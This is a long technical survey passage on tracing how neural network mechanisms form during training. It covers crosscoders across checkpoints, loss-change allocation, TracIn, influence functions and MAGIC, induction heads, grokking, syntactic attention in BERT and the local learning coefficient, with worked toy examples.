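A model's internal features may change from one checkpoint to the next, even though the input words stay the same. Suppose a model represents "plural" with one neuron early in training and another later. Anyone who followed only the first neuron would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the concept. Features are often patterns across many neurons, which makes them even harder to follow. Barez and colleagues note that a tool trained to read features at one checkpoint works less well at another, and that methods for studying change differ mainly in how they solve this problem.

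Tigges and colleagues avoid this problem by identifying heads by what they do instead of where they are. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for image classifiers. It places neurons from different epochs, and even different models, on one map according to the images that activate them most, so neurons that respond to dog faces end up close together.

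In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) learn a shared set of features for several checkpoints. They use a crosscoder, a small network that receives the internal vectors from all the checkpoints for the same text. It converts these vectors into one list of 16,384 features, most of them zero at any moment, and reconstructs each checkpoint's vector from that list. Bayazit and colleagues then use integrated gradients to estimate how much removing a feature would reduce each checkpoint's preference for the grammatical verb. They calculate each checkpoint's share of the feature's effect by dividing the absolute size of that checkpoint's effect by the total over all checkpoints.

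In a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, a feature for the noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same checkpoints. In another model, OLMo, accuracy on verb agreement had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but the internal vectors kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens.

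Shares don't show the size of an effect, so a feature that has little effect at any checkpoint can still have a share of 0.99 at one of them. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by examining the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The matching also depends on the crosscoder, which is a trained network. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, the single-model version of this tool, can learn different features with different random seeds. A feature's history is more credible if it reappears when researchers retrain the crosscoder.

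### Why a series of snapshots does not give the cause

Even a perfectly measured series is consistent with several explanations. When the head in layer 11 took over from the one in layer 5, it may have compensated for a decline that had already begun, or it may have made the older head redundant. A change elsewhere in the model could also have caused both the older head's decline and the newer head's rise. Tigges and colleagues consider some form of self-repair plausible but leave the question to future work.

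Checkpoints can be too far apart to show even the order of events. After the first 1,000 steps, Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. The heads that copy names emerge between about 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, and only three checkpoints fall in that period.

If we repeat the whole analysis with different seeds and find that in every run one head takes over a role shortly after another loses it, the pattern is probably due to the training setup rather than to a particular seed. Showing that one event causes the other still requires an experiment that changes the training.

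## Tracing a prediction to training steps and training examples

A series of checkpoints shows when a model changed, but not which training examples changed it. For a single step, we can find out by adding up each example's contribution. In the lender's first training step, one old loan raised the postcode weight by 0.06 and another lowered it by 0.02, resulting in a weight of 0.04. We can trace changes in the model's loss on any input to training examples in the same way, and add up their contributions over a whole training run.

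### Completeness along the training path

Integrated gradients divides a change in output among features by adding up slopes along a path through possible inputs. The theorem behind it works equally well for a path through possible weights:

L(θT) − L(θ0) = ∫ ∇L(θ) · dθ ≈ Σₜ ∇L(θt) · (θt+1 − θt)

L can be the loss on the training data or on a single test input, and its gradient is now taken with respect to the weights. The change in L over training is therefore the sum, over all steps, of this gradient times the change in the weights.

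In input space, the analyst chooses the baseline and the path, and both choices affect the scores. If the baseline for a photograph is a black image, the images along the path are not earlier stages of the photograph. In weight space, training determines both the baseline and the path. The baseline is the initial weights θ0, and the path is the one the optimizer took to the final weights θT. Any other path from θ0 to θT would give the same total but could divide it differently, and only the actual path consists of states that the model passed through.

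Training changes the weights in discrete steps, so we still have to choose a path from each step's weights to the next, usually a straight line. We also have to choose which loss to explain and how to divide the change in that loss, for example among weights, training examples or directions in weight space.

### Credit for weights

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided the change in the training loss among the weights. Their method, loss change allocation, gives weight i at step t the credit

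Aₜ,ᵢ = ∂L/∂θᵢ (θt) × (θt+1,ᵢ − θt,ᵢ)

A negative value means the weight helped reduce the loss. L covers the whole training set, while each step uses only a small batch, so a weight can also move in a direction that increases L.

This happened often in the small image classifiers that Lan and colleagues studied. In an average step, only 50 to 58 per cent of the weights that had any effect helped. Few weights helped consistently, and most alternated between helping and hurting.

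In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole of training when all ten runs were combined. Freezing the last layer at its initial weights lowered the final loss, but freezing the first layer didn't, because the other layers then reduced the loss less. A layer's credit therefore measures its contribution during a run and doesn't predict what would happen if the layer were frozen. *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019) used the same path integral to find which weights are responsible when a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

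The approximation with one gradient per step overstated the total fall in loss by between 75 and 4,250 per cent, because the loss surface tends to curve upwards along the path. Lan and colleagues reduced the error to less than 0.3 per cent by computing extra gradients between steps. But each of these gradients covers the entire training set, so the method is much slower than training itself.

### Credit for training examples

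Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) presented a method called TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It divides the fall in the loss on one test input among the training examples. Their co-author Mukund Sundararajan had also helped to develop integrated gradients, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls TracIn "the Integrated Gradients for training sample attribution".

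If each step uses a single training example, we can credit that example with the whole fall in test loss at that step. The credits then add up exactly to the total fall over training. TracIn approximates each of them with gradients. For training example z and test input z′, the score is

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ η × ∇ℓ(θt, z) · ∇ℓ(θt, z′)

where ℓ is the loss on one example and the sum covers the steps that used z. The score is positive if learning from z also reduced the loss on z′, and negative if it raised that loss.

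In this example, the model is f = w × x with x = 1, loss ½(w − y)², initial weight 0 and step size 0.5. The two training examples have labels 1 and 0, and the test input has label 1. The gradient of the loss for an example with label y is w − y.

| Order | Label | w | TracIn | True fall in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 then 0 | 1 | 0 → 0.5 | 0.5 × (−1) × (−1) = 0.5 | 0.375 |
| | 0 | 0.5 → 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.125 | −0.156 |
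| | Total | | 0.375 | 0.219 |
| 0 then 1 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 1 | 0 → 0.5 | 0.5 × (−1) × (−1) = 0.5 | 0.375 |
| | Total | | 0.5 | 0.375 |

TracIn overstates the fall in both runs because it applies the slope of the test loss at the start of each step to the whole step. In the step from 0 to 0.5, the slope flattens from −1 to −0.5. The slope halfway through the step, −0.75, would give the correct fall of 0.375. For this loss, the error in each step is half the squared change in w, so it is negligible when the steps are small.

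The scores also depend on the order of training, and each order's scores are correct for that run. The 0-example has no effect if it comes first, because the model already outputs 0, but if it comes second, it undoes half of what the model has just learned.

Real training uses batches, so Pruthi and colleagues divide each batch's estimated effect among its examples. They also replace the sum over all steps with a sum over a few checkpoints, scoring every example at each checkpoint. This makes the method practical but discards the order in which the examples were used. In the run where the 0-example came first, using only a checkpoint at the end would give that example a score of −0.125, although it changed nothing. Pruthi and colleagues say ignoring the order may be an advantage, since it will be different in the next run.

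"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tested TracIn by giving 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and ranking all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top 20 per cent of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two rival methods. An example's TracIn score for itself is the sum of its squared gradient norms, weighted by step size. The test therefore shows that wrongly labeled examples have large gradients, but it doesn't show whether TracIn correctly links one example to another.

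Large gradients can also distort the scores. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that outliers with very large gradients appear more influential than they are. Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from some of their lists because they ranked high for many unrelated inputs. The remaining examples can be informative. The training examples that most increased the loss on an article about the Spanish prime minister Manuel Azaña included articles about a poet and a pop singer who were also politicians, both labeled "artist".

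### Credit for directions and groups of examples

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divide the change in loss by example and by direction at the same time. A direction b is a fixed combination of weights, scaled to length 1. Their method, POLCA, credits movement along b with this change in the loss on example x:

POLCA(x, b) = (b · ∇ℓ(θt, x)) × (b · (θt+1 − θt)) + a correction for curvature

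Loss change allocation is similar to POLCA, but each of its directions is a single weight, and it uses the loss on all the data together. POLCA chooses the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature at successive checkpoints, and drops those along which the average loss rose over training. For each remaining direction, it plots each example's running total of credit over training, then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, in the hope that they depend on the same skill.

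Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, because the model learned some positions earlier than others. It didn't separate digits that required carrying a 1 from those that didn't. In the purest group, 51 per cent of the digits involved a carry, about what chance would produce. The figure was 79 per cent with loss change allocation and 97 per cent with POLCA. More than a third of POLCA's groups also showed a sharp change after the overall loss had leveled off.

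In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, 22 of 26 directions produced at least one group with a simple grammatical description. For example, one group contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and another contained similar-looking phrases in lists. The curves for these two groups moved in opposite directions.

These groups suggest what the model learned together, but Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the final labels by looking at the groups, and they didn't test whether blocking movement along a direction would prevent the skill. The results also depend again on the analyst's choices, because training fixes the path but the analyst picks the directions. The difference between 79 and 97 per cent shows how much that choice can matter. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice as an open question, and they note that larger models would need a way to find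 directions with less computation and might have too few checkpoints.

### Removing an example

The methods so far divide up what happened in a training run. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out that TracIn keeps the training set fixed, whereas the methods the survey covers before TracIn define influence by changes to that set.

The two approaches can give different answers even without approximation error. In the run with the order 1 then 0, the step on the 1-example reduced the test loss by 0.375. If we remove that example and repeat the run, w stays at 0 and the test loss ends 0.219 higher than in the original run. The numbers differ because the step on the 0-example undid part of the reduction in the original run, whereas in the repeated run it leaves w unchanged.

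Pruthi and colleagues argue that defining influence by removal is worse when the data contain near copies, because removing one copy may change nothing even if the copies together matter a lot. Occlusion can miss redundant features for the same reason. But someone deciding whether to delete an example needs to know the effect of removing it.

Influence functions estimate that effect without retraining. They ask how the finished model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. For a quantity φ, such as the loss on a test input, the rate of change is

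influence of example i on φ = −∇φ(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

Here θ* is the weights that minimize the total training loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the extra gradient from example i into the resulting shift in θ*.

If we train the small model on both examples until it converges, w is 0.5 and H is 2. The formula predicts that removing the 1-example would raise the test loss by 0.125, but the true rise is 0.375. It correctly predicts that removing the 0-example would lower the loss by 0.125. The formula describes the effect of tiny changes in an example's importance, so it can be inaccurate when an example makes up half the data.

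The assumptions are a bigger problem for neural networks. The formula requires training to have reached a minimum, but Pruthi and colleagues note that developers rarely train modern networks to convergence. H must also be invertible, and it isn't if the loss is flat in some direction, as it typically is in large networks. Users therefore add a damping term to H. They also approximate the inverse, because H has one row and one column per weight and is too large to invert exactly. The formula also ignores the order in which the model saw the training examples.

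Datamodels are more direct. We train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear model that predicts an output based on which examples were in the subset. This is essentially what LIME and KernelSHAP do, with training examples in place of input features, but each data point for the regression requires a training run. TRAK avoids most of this training by treating the network as approximately linear in its weights. It computes a gradient for every example in a handful of trained models and compresses these gradients with random projections.

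### This model or an average one

A removal estimate can describe either how a newly trained model would behave on average without a training example, or how this particular model would have behaved if its own training run had excluded that example. The table shows the rise in test loss after removing each example from the small model's training data.

| Removed example | Order 1 then 0 | Order 0 then 1 | Average |
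|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 0.219 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| Label 0 | −0.156 | 0 | −0.078 |

On average, removing the 0-example lowers the test loss by 0.078, but this is not the effect in either run.

Suppose the lender is deciding whether to drop a source of old loans before next year's retraining. It needs the average effect across training runs, since nobody knows next year's random seed. To find out whether certain loans made the current model rely on postcode, it needs the effect in the run that produced that model. Biderman and colleagues complain that data attribution researchers often confuse the two settings.

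The distinction also limits how accurate a method can be. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts: the squared difference between the prediction and the average outcome, and the variance of the outcome across runs. The variance comes from the random seed, so no method can reduce it by studying the data. If we fix the seed and the order of the data, the variance disappears, and a method can in principle predict exactly how removing training examples changes the outcome.

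### Differentiating through training

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, answers the question about the particular run. It multiplies each training example's loss by a number that is normally 1, where 0 would mean removing the example. It then computes the derivative of the final output with respect to each number, through every step of training. This derivative is called the metagradient, and an algorithm called REPLAY computes it by working backwards from the last step. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that a single metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

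Unlike TracIn, the metagradient includes an example's effect on later steps. When training uses the 1-example and then the 0-example, the final weight is 0.5a × (1 − 0.5b), where a and b are their respective multipliers. The derivatives predict that removing the 1-example would raise the test loss by 0.188 and removing the 0-example would lower it by 0.188. The actual changes are a rise of 0.219 and a fall of 0.156, so the predictions are fairly close even though each removal halves the data.

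Researchers usually test such predictions with the linear datamodeling score. They remove random subsets of the data, retrain the model each time, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1 per cent of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, while existing methods reached about 0.25. On a language model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing. Part of this gap may arise because the existing methods, including TRAK, aim to predict the average model. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20 per cent, because the effects of removal are not exactly linear.

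MAGIC computes a separate metagradient for each test input, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one input, this was much less than TRAK needed, but MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while TRAK's stays roughly constant. MAGIC also requires a training procedure whose result changes smoothly with the data, and many standard procedures don't meet this requirement. Training normally for a few hundred steps first often fixes this, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

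### The optimizer and the length of the run

Many less compute-intensive methods that follow the training path assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most current models with the AdamW optimizer. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set the size and direction of each update, so a training example can directly affect updates at later steps as well as its own.

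Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters by removing one example from one step, repeating the rest of the run, and comparing the actual effects with the predicted ones. The table shows the rank correlations for formulas based on plain gradient descent and on AdamW, at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
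|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer helped in every case, but at the highest learning rates the predictions for the small image network and Llama were still poor. As in the two-example calculation, larger steps make the linear approximation worse. The errors also accumulate during training. On the small image networks, the corrected formula ranked examples from near the end of training almost perfectly, but ranked early ones much less well.

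This is a problem for explaining how a skill arose, since the relevant examples may have appeared long before the end of training. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC in this situation. They trained language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The models saw problems that required multiplying and then adding, and had to solve 200 new problems that required adding and then multiplying.

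Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the metagradient grew by about half a per cent per step until 45 per cent of the attribution scores overflowed the computer's number format. Capping the metagradient kept the attribution scores finite, but they hardly predicted the results of retraining, with datamodeling scores of 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. Attribution over short stretches worked much better. In a larger model, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues chose four windows of 100 steps, ranging from before the skill appeared to when it was well established. The datamodeling score was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. A simpler method that multiplied gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero.

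MAGIC's success in fine-tuning therefore doesn't carry over to a complete training run from scratch. A developer can still get reliable attributions for a short period of training, but first has to know which period to examine, and has to check the scores by retraining.

### Influence that changes sign

Even an accurate total for the whole run could hide changes in an example's effect during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to associate animals and plants with their properties. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. The "dog" example helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning what animals have in common. Later, when the network had to separate mammals from birds, the same example made "sparrow" harder to learn. Retraining without "dog"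 and comparing the losses throughout training confirmed the pattern.

If a training example has opposite effects on a prediction at two stages of training, a method that adds up influence over the whole run may give a total near zero. That total might correctly predict the result of removing the example, but it would not show that the example mattered at both stages.

Lee, Smith and colleagues estimate influence separately at each checkpoint. They sample many sets of weights near the checkpoint and measure whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. This avoids inverting the Hessian and doesn't require a converged model. To test the timing, they removed examples from the small network's training for short periods only. Removal changed the losses on other examples most when the estimated influence peaked. In Pythia models, the influence between symbols such as opening and closing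 brackets also changed sign during training. But the theory behind the method describes an idealized form of learning, and its connection to ordinary gradient descent is unproven.

### Do the answers hold for other runs?

In the arithmetic experiment, the ranking of individual blocks of training text was almost entirely specific to one training run. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the correlations between rankings of the same blocks ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Such a ranking can show how much a block contributed to one model, but it doesn't indicate which blocks will matter in another run.

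Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" were two to three times as common among the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks as in the data overall, and this held across runs. They were just as common among the most harmful 5 per cent, so high scores for a type of data showed that the model was sensitive to it, but not that the data helped on balance.

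To find out which types helped, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed each one in turn and continued training from the point where the skill began to appear. They repeated this with three seeds. When they instead removed the same amount of data at random, the model solved an average of 148 of the 200 problems. It solved 126 without the simple facts and none without the worked examples. But the test problems use the same format as the worked examples, so the model may have needed those examples to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.

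## Experiments on how mechanisms form during training

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed one type of data at a time, starting at the point in training where the arithmetic skill began to appear. Barez and colleagues call this design a forked run. Researchers continue training several times from the same checkpoint, vary one factor, such as the data, the random seed or the architecture, and compare the resulting models.

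Forked runs are the counterpart of ablation, which removes part of a finished model. As Leavitt and Morcos pointed out, ablation can't show whether training needed that part. The two tests give different results for the two-weight model f = u × v × x. Setting v to 0 in the finished model reduces every output to 0. If we instead set v to 0 once, halfway through training, it grows back because its slope depends on u, and the model still learns f = x. The model fails to learn only if we hold v at 0 for the rest of training.

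Forked runs can also show when the outcome of training becomes fixed. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which Frankle and colleagues restarted training from different checkpoints, each time with different random noise. Runs that split early could end in separate regions of low loss, with higher loss on the straight line between their weights, while runs that split later tended to end in the same region.

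Comparing training methods is a looser version of this design. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to give small language models the same odd habit, such as favoring Italian food. They tuned the training so that the versions showed each habit about equally often, but tools that read a model's internals found the habit much more easily in some versions than in others. The methods differ in several ways, so the study can't isolate a cause, but it shows that a tool's success can depend on how the model was trained.

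### Induction heads

The best-studied mechanism of this kind is the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C A B, and a transformer has to predict the next one. Two attention heads in different layers produce the answer C:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C now records that B came before it.
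2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final B searches for a position that records B as the preceding token. It finds C and raises C's probability.

The rule works for any tokens, including random sequences that never occurred in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by a simple score:

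score = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

In models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed little in-context learning.

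The models' new mistakes also fit this explanation. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Researchers can find the heads in a finished model, but they can't tell from it that the heads appeared at the same time as the ability. The shared timing doesn't prove that one caused the other, however. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for large models, and they acknowledge that learning to combine layers could have produced both the heads and the ability.

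They therefore changed the architecture. Attention matches queries with keys, and in a one-layer model the key of C contains no information about the B before it, so an induction head can't form. The "smeared key" adds that information by mixing each key with the previous one:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models gained the in-context learning they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so the result also counts against that alternative explanation. However, smeared keys might help other mechanisms, and Olsson and colleagues consider this evidence weak for large models.

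Ablations gave stronger evidence for small models. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their largest models, and they warn that the mechanism could change while the in-context learning score stays at 0.4.

### Heads that change roles

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in few-shot learning, where a prompt contains several solved examples and the model has to solve another problem. The output of a function-vector head encodes the task that the examples illustrate. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability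 of the correct answer.

Some heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, so removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left these shared heads in place, removing induction heads from models with over 1 billion weights hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it far more. The two studies used the same name for different abilities, and on the score that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, although the difference shrank with size.

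Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens into training, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. This could explain why function-vector heads in the finished models still score higher than most heads on tests of induction.

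Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be a stepping stone to function-vector heads, the more complex mechanism. The checkpoints are also consistent with heads that come to perform several functions at once, so that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads. To find out whether function-vector heads need induction heads, researchers would have to prevent induction heads from forming in a training run, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

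### An ability that fades

In-context learning can also disappear during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. A model could label the last character either by copying the label of a matching character in the sequence or by using the label it had learned in training. To tell these strategies apart, they tested the models on familiar characters with new labels. The models learned to copy and then gradually lost the ability, while their training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings found no decline because training ended before this ability peaked.

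Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, combined layers from different checkpoints of one run of a two-layer version to find where the change happened. When they paired the final second layer with the first layer from an earlier checkpoint, the combined network behaved almost exactly like the original at that checkpoint, except very early in training. When they fixed the first layer at a checkpoint and let the second continue to change, behavior stayed almost the same. The switch between strategies therefore happened in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own token instead. The second layer kept its induction heads, but they became part of a strategy that picks, from the labels in the sequence, the one the character had in training.

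Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys cut the finished network's accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, where chance is 50. This dependence is hard to explain from the finished network alone, because a one-layer network can learn the same final strategy. The two-layer network apparently depends on both layers because it reused parts of its earlier copying circuit during training.

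These networks are tiny and their data is artificial. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* that fine-tuning a large language model on suitable prompts can produce similar behavior, but this doesn't show that copying fades in ordinary training. Singh, Chan and colleagues also found that penalizing large weights may preserve copying.

### Grokking

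A network groks when it learns its training examples quickly but begins to generalize to new ones only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but most of the others wrong. Its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 epochs.

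The finished network adds by rotation. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it represents the number a as an angle of 2πka/113, using the angle's sine and cosine. It then combines the angles for a and b with the trigonometric identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for the sine. Each possible answer c receives a score close to a weighted sum over frequencies:

score of c = Σₖ weightₖ × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

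Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer. The network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. For 100 + 20, frequency 14 alone gives the correct answer, 7, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 15 a score of 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They then applied the same two ablations to earlier checkpoints to obtain two progress measures:

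- Restricted loss: the loss when only the key frequencies remain. It falls as the trigonometric mechanism forms.
- Excluded loss: the loss when the key frequencies are gone. It shows how well the network does without the mechanism.

Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on new pairs jumped, and they revealed three stages:

1. Memorization: the network learns the training pairs by heart.
2. Circuit formation: the trigonometric mechanism grows, while accuracy on new pairs remains low.
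3. Cleanup: weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero, removes the memorizing components, and accuracy on new pairs jumps.

A researcher who examined only the finished network could recover the algorithm but would not learn that the network had first memorized its examples. Judging by the accuracy curve alone, they would conclude that the mechanism formed later than it did. But Nanda and colleagues had to analyze the finished network before they could define the progress measures.

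*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that memorizing and generalizing circuits compete, and that weight decay favors the circuit that produces the same outputs with smaller weights. Barez and colleagues note that this theory correctly predicted two new phenomena. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing after further training on too little data. The other is semi-grokking, in which a network generalizes late and only partially.

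A progress measure also depends on describing the mechanism in the right terms. Researchers who looked for frequencies in networks that multiply modulo a prime found almost all of them in use, so they had no short list to track. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks turn multiplication into addition by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When each number is represented by its exponent, only a few frequencies remain.

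### Syntactic attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) observed a mechanism forming in BERT and interfered with it. BERT learns by filling in masked words. In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to "builds" and another might link "nests" to "ugly".

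The researchers measured this structure by how often the heads' attention identified the word that each word grammatically depends on. They measured grammatical ability by whether the model preferred the correct one of two slightly different sentences. In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The structure appeared abruptly at the start of this fall, and grammatical ability jumped afterwards.

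Comparing finished models had suggested that the structure didn't matter, because its strength did not correlate with ability across seeds. To test whether it did, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + c × Σ (strongest attention between two grammatically linked words)

A positive c suppresses the structure and a negative c encourages it. With suppression throughout training, neither the structure nor the jump in grammatical ability appeared within the 300,000 steps analyzed. The original experiment shows no later recovery, although Barez and colleagues describe the result as a delay. Encouraging the structure throughout training lowered the loss early on but led to a worse model later.

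Brief suppression had the opposite effect. Models whose penalty ended after 3,000 steps did better than ordinary ones well after both had acquired the structure, but the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues infer that the structure competes with another useful strategy, which emerged at about 6,000 steps in the suppressed models.

The experiment with permanent suppression doesn't show whether a network needs syntactic attention to learn grammar or only to apply what it has learned, because a network that can't attend to linked words would have trouble with grammar at any stage.

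### The local learning coefficient

Restricted loss and syntactic attention scores can only track a mechanism that researchers already know about. The local learning coefficient (LLC) does not have this limitation. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many settings of the weights give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near θ* whose loss is less than ε above the loss at θ*. For small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor that some models need,

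V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. A smaller value means the volume shrinks more slowly as ε falls, so more of the nearby weights work almost as well.

The one-weight model A has loss ½(1 − w)², which is below ε when w is within √(2ε) of 1. This interval's length is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. If the loss rises this way in d independent directions, λ is d/2. Model B has two weights, but its λ is also ½, because every pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly and only moving off that curve raises the loss. The coefficient therefore reflects a model's effective complexity rather than its number of weights.

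Researchers can't measure such volumes directly in a large network, so they estimate λ by sampling weights near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises. The definition assumes that θ* is a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one.

Barez and colleagues report that in whole transformers, changes in the estimated LLC coincided with known events in training, including the formation of specialized heads. Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of individual heads in a two-layer transformer by varying one head's weights at a time. Heads with similar functions followed similar curves through training, while the curves of heads with different functions diverged. Using these curves, they found a previously undocumented type of circuit that memorizes common token sequences, including ones with gaps, such as "neither ... nor". Heads with a high LLC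 tended to memorize more of these sequences, while those with a low LLC tended to follow simple rules such as induction.

The estimates for single heads take a lot of computation and have been made only for toy models. In the whole-model studies, researchers matched changes in the LLC to events they already knew about, so the results don't show that the LLC could have predicted those events.

### Are the sudden changes real?

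Some jumps in performance come from how researchers measure it. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 60 per cent of the time. If the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right 0.6 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per digit, that rises to 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent per digit, to 60 per cent. The skill improves steadily, but a test that counts only perfect answers makes it seem to appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities that seem to emerge abruptly in larger models are artifacts of this kind of measurement.

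Kendiukhov, like Barez and colleagues, concludes that this explains only some cases, because other studies found sharp changes in continuous measures. Olsson and colleagues' score is a difference between losses, Nanda and colleagues saw the delay in the loss on new pairs as well as in accuracy, and Chen and colleagues also found their breaks with continuous measures. POLCA suggests that the opposite error is also possible, since a smooth average loss can hide sharp changes on groups of examples.

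A network's behavior can change sharply even when its components change gradually. In grokking, the mechanism grew gradually before accuracy jumped. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result from *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). In that paper's controlled experiments, many heads developed induction gradually, and their combined effect produced the abrupt change. A search for a single head that changed suddenly could find nothing.

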